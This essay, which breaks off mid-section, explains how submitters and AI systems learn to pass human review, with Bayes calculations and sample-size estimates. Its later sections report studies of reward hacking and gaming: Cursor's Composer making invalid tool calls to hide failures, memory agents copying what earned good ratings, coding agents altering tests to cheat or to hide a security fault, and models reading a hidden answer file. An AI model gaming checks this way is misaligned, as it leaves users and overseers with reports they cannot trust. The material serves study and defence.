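# Submissions optimized to pass human review: how AI systems learn from approvals and how to keep a review reliable

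## What an approval tells you, and how it comes to tell you less

Journals send manuscripts to peer reviewers, drug regulators read trial dossiers, and procurement offices judge written bids for public contracts. In each case, a person decides whether to approve a document without being able to directly observe what matters. AI systems now help write such documents, and a system with access to enough past verdicts can learn which features of a document go with approval. Its later documents may then pass more often without being any better in the respect the review is meant to check.

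The gatekeeper is the person or office whose approval a submission needs. The submitter is the person, firm or AI system that prepares submissions and sees the decisions on them. For example, a procurement office hires contractors to maintain a city's roads. Its review is meant to find firms that can do the work properly and on time, but the office cannot see this in advance. It sees only a written bid, with a method statement, a schedule, references and a price. Its reviewers approve or reject each bid and send the bidder a short statement of reasons. The approvals, rejections and reasons make up the decision record, from which a submitter can learn.

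Suppose that 30 of every 100 bids are good, meaning that they come from firms that can do the work. The reviewers approve 90% of the good bids and, by mistake, 10% of the bad ones. That 10% is the false-pass rate, the share of bad submissions that the gatekeeper approves. Out of 100 bids, the reviewers approve 27 good ones and 7 bad ones, so approval raises the chance that a bid is good from 30% to 79% (27 of 34).

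Now suppose submitters learn enough from the decision record to raise the false-pass rate to 50%. The office still approves its 27 good bids, but it also approves 35 bad ones, so only 44% of approved bids are good. The reviewers apply the same criteria as carefully as before, but the bad bids now look more like good ones.

| False-pass rate | Good bids approved, per 100 bids | Bad bids approved, per 100 bids | Chance that an approved bid is good |
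|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| 30% | 27 | 21 | 56% |
| 50% | 27 | 35 | 44% |
| 90% | 27 | 63 | 30% |

The table follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that an approved bid is good equal the odds before the review multiplied by the ratio of the good bids' pass rate to the bad bids' pass rate. At the start, the odds before the review are 3:7 and good bids pass 9 times as often as bad ones, so the odds after an approval are 27:7. When good and bad bids pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and an approval doesn't change the odds. If bad bids passed more often than good ones, an approval would lower the odds that a bid is good.

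The share of submitted bids that are good matters as much as the reviewers' skill. If only 10 of every 100 bids were good, the same reviewers, with the same 10% false-pass rate, would approve 9 good bids and 9 bad ones. An influx of bids from unqualified firms can therefore halve the odds that an approved bid is good, or worse, before any submitter has learned anything about the office.

The office also can't detect the problem from its approval totals. When the false-pass rate rises from 10% to 50%, approvals rise from 34 to 62 per 100 bids. But approvals would also rise to 62 if the false-pass rate stayed at 10% and the share of good bids grew from 30% to 65%, and in that case 94% of approved bids would be good. Gaming means changing a submission so that it is more likely to pass without better serving the purpose of the review, whereas improvement makes it more likely to pass because it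 serves that purpose better. Both can produce the same approval figures, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as how the contracts turned out.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes this kind of decline. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart found it striking that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Reserve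 Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law.

Goodhart meant the line as a joke and says that it rested on limited observation. A gatekeeper can take it as a warning but can't use it to predict how far or how fast an approval will lose its value. Goodhart adds that authorities that have set a target also want to show that they met it, and may hold back when they notice manipulation. People who quote the law usually leave this out. A procurement office that reports its growing list of approved suppliers as an achievement has little reason to look for the 35 bad ones.

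The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) discusses the spread of audit in British universities, where auditors examined the institution's provision for education more than the education itself. The road office is in much the same position when it reads a method statement. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, gives recent examples from British universities of academics who fit their research topics to what they think journals expect, and staff who tune their teaching indicators. HEPI notes that some of this is defensive, because people are trying to survive in a demanding system.

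*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a good measure can fail when people aim at it, only one of which requires an opponent who sets out to manipulate the measure. Another is imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will rarely be the best players. A third is extrapolation, where strong selection pushes submissions into a range in which the old correlation no longer holds.

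The remaining mechanism, probably the one a procurement office will meet most often, is that a feature can accompany quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) explains this with the length of an AI system's answers. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and anyone who selects answers by that score gets longer answers that are no better. Similarly, experienced contractors write detailed lists of risks in their bids because they have run into those risks, but a novice can copy such a list and win approval without that experience.

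How bad the failure gets depends on how the errors in the measure are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a very simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the highest-scoring cases a higher score goes with a worse result. For the road office, that would mean a few bids were so much more persuasive than their merits justified that the top of the ranking was the worst place to look for a good one. Only data on outcomes can show whether any real review has errors distributed this way.

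### Reusing what passed is enough

Even an honest firm selects for approval if it keeps its successful bids as templates and throws away the rejected ones, whether or not anyone there thinks about the reviewers.

The most careful demonstration is a simulation of scientific publishing in *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016), where journals decide which results to publish. In it, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. The more effort a laboratory puts into avoiding false positives, the fewer studies it completes. Journals publish every positive new result and no negative ones. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and one with a strong publication record founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Effort collapses even though no laboratory cheats or adjusts its methods to please a journal, because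 careless laboratories publish more and so more new laboratories inherit their methods.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and got the same main result. They also found a coding error in the original that had hidden a brief period when laboratories did almost nothing but repeat published studies, but correcting it did not change the conclusion. In their run, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 67%. By the same calculation as for bids, with the model's 80% chance of detecting a true effect, the chance that a new published finding is true falls from 64% to about 12%. A hypothesis picked at random is true 10% of the time, so journal acceptance has become almost worthless as evidence, even though the model doesn't assume that anyone wants this outcome.

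In Smaldino and McElreath's original simulations, a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost a hundred times what it had gained from that finding. Checking slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications.

This simulation has a reward for quantity built in, so it shows that selection alone can do the damage, but not how much of the damage in real science came about that way. The same paper gathers 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power for small effects was 24%, with no sign of improvement despite decades of advice. Smaldino and McElreath call their empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive, which seems right. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) later stated the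 conditions more generally as a bottleneck that people must get through and exploitable metrics that determine who succeeds. A procurement competition can easily meet both conditions.

Selection alone does not ruin a test, though, since rejecting bad submissions is selection too and reviews can still work. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) compares selecting systems with training them to pass, using a test for whether an AI system has the aims its developers intended. Suppose that 10% of systems have the right aims, and that the test passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. If developers discard each system that fails and start afresh with an unrelated idea, the first system to pass has a 50% chance of having the right aims, by Bayes' rule. If they instead train a system until it passes, the chance is probably near 10%, provided that a bad system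 needs only a small change to pass.

MacDermott describes a donor who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. The donor will probably find one by stopping strangers in the street and asking them to translate a phrase. If the donor instead puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, the first passer-by with a translation app takes the money.

The difference is whether anything carries over from one attempt to the next. When the road office rejects a bid and an unrelated firm sends in a new one, the 79% doesn't change. When the rejected firm rewrites its bid to address the reasons it was given, the 79% starts to fall, unless the firm has also changed how it would do the work. Real cases fall between these extremes, so the difference is one of degree. MacDermott concedes that developers normally use earlier scores to choose what to try next. *When is it better to train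 on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, objects that training and testing were never cleanly separate, since almost any training objective already has some correlation with what the test measures.

### The independent-audit argument

A firm learns about reviewers slowly, one letter at a time, but an AI system can contain a model of human judgment and consult it on every draft. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that such a system leaves people less able to check its work. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities, but its argument applies to any submitter.

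The argument starts by distinguishing what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it. Approval is one such procedure, and people give it with limited time and information. A machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people will approve is therefore a model of the procedure. The next premise is that a system with such a model will produce work suited partly to being good and partly to winning approval. These targets coincide for much of the work, but where they differ, the system may have fitted its work to approval at the expense of quality. The last premise is that the people who audit the work also use human judgment, which the system has modelled. The output and the audit therefore share information, which makes the audit less independent and a pass weaker evidence than it would be for a system that had modelled only the subject.

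Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a system that designs the public transport network for a new city. Its developers test it on an invented city, then on stranger ones. The designs look sensible and come with arguments and metrics in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the developers should go ahead depends on what information the system has. If it has information about transport but none about its judges, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no way of optimizing for appearance. If it has a model of its judges, the developers must consider how much easier it is to produce a design that only looks good than one that is good. They compare this to an exam. A student's mark reflects knowledge of the material if that is what the student studied. If the student studied past papers, higher marks increasingly reflect skill at passing the exam.

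Keeping human models out of the system would not remove the problem entirely. If the auditors reject a flawed design, the developers will adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the auditors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop pressure, and they distinguish it from in-loop pressure, which arises when a system consults its own model of approval while it works. They expect the outer loop to do less harm because it repeats less often. A procurement office might reject a firm's bids a few times a year, while a system with an internal model of the office can reject a thousand drafts in an afternoon.

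The argument is conceptual and explicitly not meant to be decisive. One objection is that the effect may be small. A system whose aims are right has no reason to exploit its auditors' blind spots, so getting the aims right could matter far more than keeping the audit independent. This objection carries some weight for a developer but much less for a gatekeeper, who did not build the system and must deal with submitters whose aim is to win the contract.

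Another objection is that a system ignorant of people would be of little use. Kumar and Garrabrant grant much of this, noting that a transport network is for human passengers and that even the statement of the task carries information about what people want. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation published by Bensinger (2021). If people supervise how a system reasons, as well as what it produces, the system will learn about them from the supervision. Shah thought the supervision was probably worthwhile anyway. Garrabrant had also come to put his worry in terms of supervision. He thought that an observer who looks inside a system that models people will struggle to tell legitimate reasoning about them from the beginnings of manipulation.

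Shah and Garrabrant did agree that the task matters. Shah guessed, with a number he admitted to making up, that a physics system might learn ten times as much about people if it got feedback on its reasoning, whereas in sales or marketing the feedback would add perhaps 1%, because the work is already about people. Writing bids is closer to sales than to physics. A system that does it well will know a good deal about readers in general, and a gatekeeper cannot prevent that. But much of what a system learns about one office's own reviewers has to come from that office's decisions, and some designs try to give a system the contract's requirements while withholding information about the people who will judge the bid.

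## Estimating how fast your decisions can be learned

How many decisions a submitter needs depends on how much information each one carries, and a bare verdict carries little. The usual unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an office approves a share p of submissions, a verdict carries at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This comes to one bit at an approval rate of 50% and 0.92 at the road office's original 34%. An office that approves only 5% reveals 0.29 bits per verdict, because a submitter learns little from a rejection it expected. Disagreement among reviewers lowers the figure further. If an office approves half of all submissions but 10% of its verdicts flip at random, each verdict carries 0.53 bits about the office's criteria, or 0.28 if 20% flip.

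Written reasons give a learner far more information than a bare approval or rejection. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares kinds of feedback for a learner that must find a hidden sequence of correct steps. To adapt its example to bids, suppose a bid has ten sections, each section can be written in five ways, and the office accepts only one way for each.

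| What the submitter hears after a rejection | Most rejections before it finds the accepted bid |
|---|---|
| Only that the bid failed | about 9.8 million |
| Which section was the first to fail | 40 |
| What that section should have said | 10 |
| The complete accepted bid | 1 |

The difficulty of learning grows exponentially with the number of sections when the feedback is a bare verdict, but only linearly when the feedback gives the location of the first error. The proofs assume that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback isn't misleading, so the learner would learn much less from a letter made of stock phrases.

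*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage in practice. In its method, a language model reads the written record of its attempts, including error messages and unmet criteria, and uses it to rewrite its own instructions. Across six tasks, the results were on average 6% better than those of a standard method that learns from scores alone, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. Software scored these tasks, so the ratio may be different for human reviewers. The method can also use explanations that human graders write.

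A low figure in bits also doesn't guarantee that a system will learn slowly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, offers an explanation for why language models improve so fast in reinforcement learning, even though a very long attempt may earn only a pass or a fail. Large gains can appear within ten rounds of training, each with many attempts. The proposed explanation is that the model has already learned most of what it needs from ordinary text, and the few bits it gets from reinforcement learning are all relevant to the task. By the same reasoning, a system that already writes competent bids only has to learn one office's particular preferences.

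### How long it takes to detect one feature

Suppose that some feature of a bid, such as a detailed list of risks, raises the approval rate from 20% to 35%. A submitter that compares bids with and without the list has to tell this difference from luck. The usual scientific standard allows a 5% chance of seeing an effect where none exists (5% significance) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of bids in each group must then be about

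n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates without and with the feature. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the two values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135. The comparison therefore takes 135 bids with the list and 135 without, 270 in all.

The total is this large because each verdict reveals very little about the list of risks. At these approval rates, a verdict carries up to 0.85 bits of information, but only about 0.02 bits concern the list. The rest reflects the price, the references and everything else in the bid.

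A firm that bids ten times a year needs 27 years to collect 270 decisions, and by then the office will have different reviewers and probably different criteria. But a software vendor that drafts bids for many firms can pool the decisions on all their bids, so that one system learns from all of them. If it pools 10,000 decisions a year, it collects 270 in about ten days.

| Approval rate without and with the feature | Total decisions | One firm, 10 bids a year | Vendor, 10,000 decisions a year |
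|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 2,180 | 218 years | 80 days |
| 20% and 35% | 270 | 27 years | 10 days |
| 20% and 50% | 72 | 7 years | 3 days |

These figures assume that half of the bids have the feature. If only one in ten has it, the vendor needs about 855 decisions instead of 270, which still takes only a month. The vendor can also test many features on the same set of bids. If it tests 100 features that make no difference, about five will pass the 5% test by luck, so a careful analyst would tighten the standard to 0.05% for each. That raises the number of decisions needed from 270 to about 640, which takes 23 days.

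A single firm needs 27 years to be reasonably sure, but it may lose little by acting on a guess much sooner. After two years, with ten bids of each kind, the list of risks would already have the better record about 70% of the time. However, the formula assumes that the bids are otherwise alike. If experienced contractors write most of the detailed lists, even a vendor with thousands of decisions may credit the list with approvals that were due to the contractors' experience.

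Trials also take a single firm many hours. Deltek, which sells software to government contractors, reports in its 2026 survey that they spend an average of 84 hours on a proposal. At that rate, 270 proposals take 22,680 hours. The trials add no work for the AI vendor, because its customers would have submitted those bids anyway.

A gatekeeper can run the same calculation on its own files. It needs the number of decisions it makes in a year, the largest share of them that any one vendor or consultant sees, and the approval rates with and without a feature that is easy to copy. For example, if an agency decides 20,000 applications a year and one vendor handles 5% of them, the vendor sees 1,000 decisions a year and can detect a rise in the approval rate from 20% to 35% in about 14 weeks. The vendor's share is usually the hardest number to find, and the agency may have to ask applicants which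 tools they used.

### Pooling in practice

Medical billing in the United States has worked this way for years. Doctors submit claims to insurers, which pay or deny them, and the company athenahealth handles claims for many practices. *Athenahealth* (Chen, Palm and Zenios, 2009) describes a system that learns insurers' rules and applies them to claims from the company's clients. According to KMWorld's *Data drives decision making in healthcare*, a team at the company watches for changes in denials across its clients. When a new pattern appears, an analyst looks for the cause and adds a rule to the shared software to prevent more denials like it. In October 2025, athenahealth said it was testing AI agents that search insurers' websites for policy changes so that it could update its rules sooner.

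Much of this is probably the correction of honest errors, which insurers should welcome, but the same arrangement would spread a trick to every client just as quickly. Vendors of bid-writing software make similar promises. AutogenAI advertises that the best proposal software "learns from every outcome". A procurement office would want to know whether a vendor's product learns from each customer's outcomes separately or from everyone's together.

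Pooling can also make it faster to learn a new reviewer's preferences. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) treats each person's preferences as a weighted mix of a few basic ones that many people share. Once the system has learned the basic preferences from many people, it only has to estimate the weights for a new person. This takes about ten answers from that person, up to 30 times fewer than the standard approach. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) similarly trains a shared starting point from which a model adapts to each user. In the 2025 experiments, the system chose which pairs of responses people compared, which a bidder can't do with a procurement officer. Even so, a vendor that knows an office's other reviewers well may need far fewer decisions to learn a new reviewer's preferences.

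### A fixed checklist

Learning is much faster when the rule is simple and never changes. Suppose an office requires certain items from a list of 20, and approves a bid if and only if it contains all the required items. A submitter has one approved bid that contains all 20, but doesn't know which are required. It can resubmit the bid with a different item missing each time, and each rejection shows that the missing item is required. After at most 20 trials, it knows the whole rule. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) shows that n trials are enough for any rule of this kind with n items. For 20 items, no method can guarantee success in fewer than 20 trials, because there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets of required items and each verdict gives at most one bit of information.

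Here a submitter can learn the entire rule from 20 verdicts, while in the earlier example it took 270 to learn the effect of one feature. The checklist office makes no mistakes and nothing else in the bid affects its verdict, so each verdict can provide a full bit of information about the rule. If one verdict in ten were reversed at random, the submitter would have to test each item about seven times and go by the majority, 140 trials in all, to be roughly 95% sure of the complete list. Starting from an approved bid is just as important, because a submitter whose bid lacks several required items is rejected whichever single item it adds, and learns almost nothing from the rejection.

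### When the rule is hidden and more complicated

Lowd and Meek also studied spam filters that weigh almost 290,000 features of a message. In their simulation, a sender tried to get a spam message past the filter by changing as few words as possible. When the search could get started, it typically took between 9,000 and 261,000 trial messages, depending on the filter and the list of words the sender could use. More than half the time, the number of changes was within 17% of the minimum. The sender managed this with only partial knowledge of the filter, and a submitter likewise needs only a bid that passes, not a full understanding of how you decide.

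These results assume that trials are free, that the sender knows which features might count, and that the filter is consistent and doesn't change. Lowd and Meek leave open what happens when a filter is noisy, when it changes, or when the sender can only see its decisions on other people's messages. Human reviewers disagree and change their criteria, and bids are too expensive to submit by the thousand.

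Later work on strategic classification, the study of applicants who alter what they present to pass a decision rule, comes closer to this situation. Much of it assumes that applicants know the rule, as *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) does. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) dropped that assumption in a simulation with real loan data. Each applicant saw the decisions on a sample of other applicants, inferred the rule from them, and changed features such as available credit. With 128 decisions to learn from, some applicants changed their features in the right direction and others almost arbitrarily. With 1,024, most changed them in the right direction, but many did not change them enough to be approved.

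These applicants only had to observe decisions, as a vendor with a pooled record can. But they faced a fixed rule without noise, and they saw every feature it used. Ghalme and colleagues also mention a German project that pooled volunteers' data to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit score.

Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, instead assume applicants have beliefs about which rule is in force, based on its past use. They prove that finding the best response to these beliefs is computationally intractable in general, though not for simple scoring rules with few features. This protects a complicated review only a little, since a submitter can gain a lot without finding the best response.

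The rule itself may also change. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules, where each rule has γ times the weight of the one that replaced it. With γ = 0.9, their memory covers roughly the last ten rules. In the worst case, the gatekeeper then makes more mistakes than if it had announced the current rule, by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is ten here. In some of those mistakes, the gatekeeper rejects qualified applicants who are still adapting to an old rule, so slow learning isn't always good for the gatekeeper.

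Shao and colleagues also consider applicants that use standard trial-and-error learning algorithms. Even with only two possible rules, one of them perfect, the gatekeeper's mistakes can grow without limit, because such applicants keep trying inferior options. The usual guarantees of how fast a learner improves don't apply either, because each applicant has different options and there may be too many to try. The model assumes that applicants see past rules in full and that some rule makes no mistakes. A human panel has no written rule that applicants could see or that could be free of mistakes, so the sample-size formula, applied to the office's own files, is a better guide for it than any of these bounds.

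A review is easy to learn when most of these conditions hold:

- The office decides thousands of similar submissions a year, and submitters can send in as many as they like.
- One vendor or consultant sees the verdicts on many submitters' work. This usually matters most, because it multiplies the number of decisions without any submitter bidding more often.
- The same reviewers apply the same criteria for longer than it takes to collect the decisions.
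- Rejections come with specific reasons, which submitters also need in order to improve.
- Verdicts come quickly. Twenty trials in a row take ten years if each verdict takes six months, and less than three weeks if it takes a day.

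## How AI systems learn from approvals today: retraining, memory and practice reviewers

There is very little direct evidence of AI systems learning the preferences of particular officials. Researchers have studied systems that learn from software users, simulated customers, automated tests and AI reviewers. They have published almost nothing on systems that see a procurement office's decisions and then write bids for that same office, and a vendor with such results would have little commercial reason to share them. The argument that AI systems can learn an official's preferences is therefore based on related examples, some much closer than others.

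These examples differ most in how many of the gatekeeper's decisions the learning uses. A developer who retrains a model on people's decisions may need millions. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps) can keep notes on what passed without changing its model, so a single decision can change what it does. A submitter can also test drafts on a practice reviewer, a model that imitates the gatekeeper, without using any of the gatekeeper's decisions.

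### Retraining on accepted and rejected work

The company Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change as they type and may show it as a suggestion. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing a key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions.

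Training of this kind needs a reward, a number for each outcome whose average the training tries to raise. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model does best if it makes a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and shows nothing otherwise. A developer who wanted a 60% threshold would use rewards of 0.4 and −0.6. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

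Nobody tells the model what the chance of acceptance is. Its behaviour varies at random, users accept or reject the results, and each decision then adjusts the model according to the formula

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

Here J is the average reward, θ stands for the model's internal parameters, π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward for that action. An acceptance makes similar suggestions more likely in similar situations, and a rejection makes them less likely. The acceptance has a larger effect because its reward is three times as large.

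Jain presumes that the model forms an internal estimate of whether users will accept a suggestion, although Cursor never trains one separately. If Jain is right, ordinary training on acceptances can produce the internal model of human approval that Kumar and Garrabrant worried about.

The formula only works on actions by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can train the next one. In 2025, a cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, each cycle covers 25 to 33 million requests, only some of which lead to a suggestion.

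The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all of the higher accept rate came from a fall in rejected suggestions. Similarly, a procurement office might welcome a firm that bids only when it has a fair chance, because this saves reviewers time, but the office's approval rate would rise even if the bids it approved were no better. Jain doesn't report whether the accepted code improved.

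*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. The company collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, checks that the new version hasn't become worse at standard tasks, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but an edit that stays in the code is better evidence of usefulness than a keypress.

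Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. It reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on Composer's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the share of responses with edits was falling.

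Both tricks used an outcome that the scoring left out. Most reviews have such outcomes, including withdrawn applications, incomplete applications returned without a decision, and long exchanges of questions. If a procurement office leaves these out of its statistics, a system trained on those statistics can improve its score by steering applications that would be rejected into one of these outcomes instead.

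Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in this kind of training than in a simulation, because real users complain, and each attempt to cheat then serves as a bug report. That is reasonable for Cursor, which can see the reward and the model's behaviour and repair the reward within hours. A procurement office sees only the finished bids. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. When the reward is an approval, it is uncertain whether it does.

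An AI system is unlikely to learn one office's preferences through this kind of retraining. According to Jackson and colleagues, users' reactions are so noisy that the training needs large batches of them to make progress, and an office that decides a few hundred bids a year can't supply those. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for specific organizations, the closest thing to a published plan for learning a particular group's preferences. However, the customer's own programmers would be the ones accepting the output, and they want the product to suit them. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback in words to the training, because an attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, making it hard to tell which step earned the reward. Written reasons for a rejection could help a bid-writing system in the same way.

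### Notes on what worked

An agent with a memory carries out a task, receives a rating, stores a note about what it did and how it went, and reads the relevant notes when a similar task comes up. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, never change.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such notes in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's attempts to improve itself have unintended and harmful results. Their main memory experiment had 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent read a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them, then handled a new request. The researchers ran the cases on seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and had both an AI judge and a human judge assess the responses.

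In one example, a customer service agent whose memory showed that refunds had coincided with good ratings offered a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. In a medical case, the agent told a patient who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good feedback before. Leading models chose what had scored well in the past over the interests of the customer or the business in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without the memory, none of the seven models did so in any case. Instructing the models to treat memories as reference material and decide independently lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

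The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the percentages measure how readily an agent follows a misleading record, not how often such records arise. A longer simulation gives some evidence about whether they arise without being planted. An agent built on the model Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first, then deteriorated suddenly at round 60. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and it then began treating refunds as a way to get high ratings.

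A careful analyst might want 270 decisions before concluding that one feature of a bid helped it get approved, but this agent changed its behaviour after what seems to have been a single good rating. An agent that learns from so little evidence will often be wrong about what earned the approval. That is of little help to reviewers, because a mistaken lesson can make later submissions worse without making them more likely to pass.

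Shao, Ren and colleagues also let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% when given the strategies, although the repairs were unrelated to harmful code.

Memory can also bring real improvement. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested agents on 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank, giving them each task four times. All the agents could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents. Some also wrote a short rule after each attempt, such as what to do in a given situation or what to avoid. With the model Mistral Large, agents that learned only whether each attempt had succeeded had 1.6 times the success rate of agents without memory, and agents that also received the correct solution after a failure had 2.6 times the success rate of agents without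 memory. The agents that received correct solutions also solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agents without memory never solved.

Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and repeated tasks are a favourable test for any memory system. Still, the experiment resembles a firm resubmitting a rejected bid after reading the reviewers' reasons. The main difference is that the experiment's verdicts were always right. They came from checking whether the bank's database ended up in the correct state, so agents that learned from them learned to do the job. If the verdicts had come from a reviewer who sometimes approved bad work, the same procedure would have stored that work as a success.

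In the same study, Mistral Large did better with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 did better with Mistral Large's notes, though by a smaller margin. The memory system shares its notes with every agent connected to it. A consultancy could therefore build up notes on an office over several years, use them for all its clients and keep them when it switches to a different AI model. Like a software vendor, it would be pooling decisions, but far fewer of them.

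### Lessons that spread too far

An agent's notes often leave out the circumstances that made a lesson right. In experiments reported in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The agents wrote 599 notes about these sessions. Of these, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, and many turned a remark about one chore into a standing rule.

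The same researchers gave agents ten sessions of legitimate repairs, in which the code was right and the agents needed to update an outdated test. They then gave the agents problems where the test contradicted the specification, so the agents could pass only by cheating. With notes from the earlier repairs, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs, compared with 29% without them. For Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, the rate barely changed, from 18% to 19%. In another set of cases, the test was right and the code had a dangerous fault. In one, a permission check gave administrator rights to unknown users. Agents with notes from the repairs hid this fault by altering the test in 33 of 60 attempts, and agents without memory never did.

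Nobody in the earlier sessions had asked for cheating or rewarded it. By the same process, a planning officer who waives a survey for one small extension might later receive applications prepared as if the survey were optional. Reading an agent's notes would only partly reveal the problem, because in the experiments on confirmation, how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often the agent later acted unsafely.

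A loophole is also easy to reuse once an agent has found it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models each play 20 series of ten games of the word puzzle Wordle, with the answer in a hidden file and full memory of the earlier games in the series. The models often needed several games before they first opened the file, but after that they almost always opened it again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation could be enough. An agent that has found the file knows where to look, and it may have been more inclined to cheat from the start in the series where it found the file. Two other models never opened the file in this test.

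### Copying what others got approved

Many gatekeepers publish the submissions they approve, so an agent can also learn by copying other submitters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% broke the rule.

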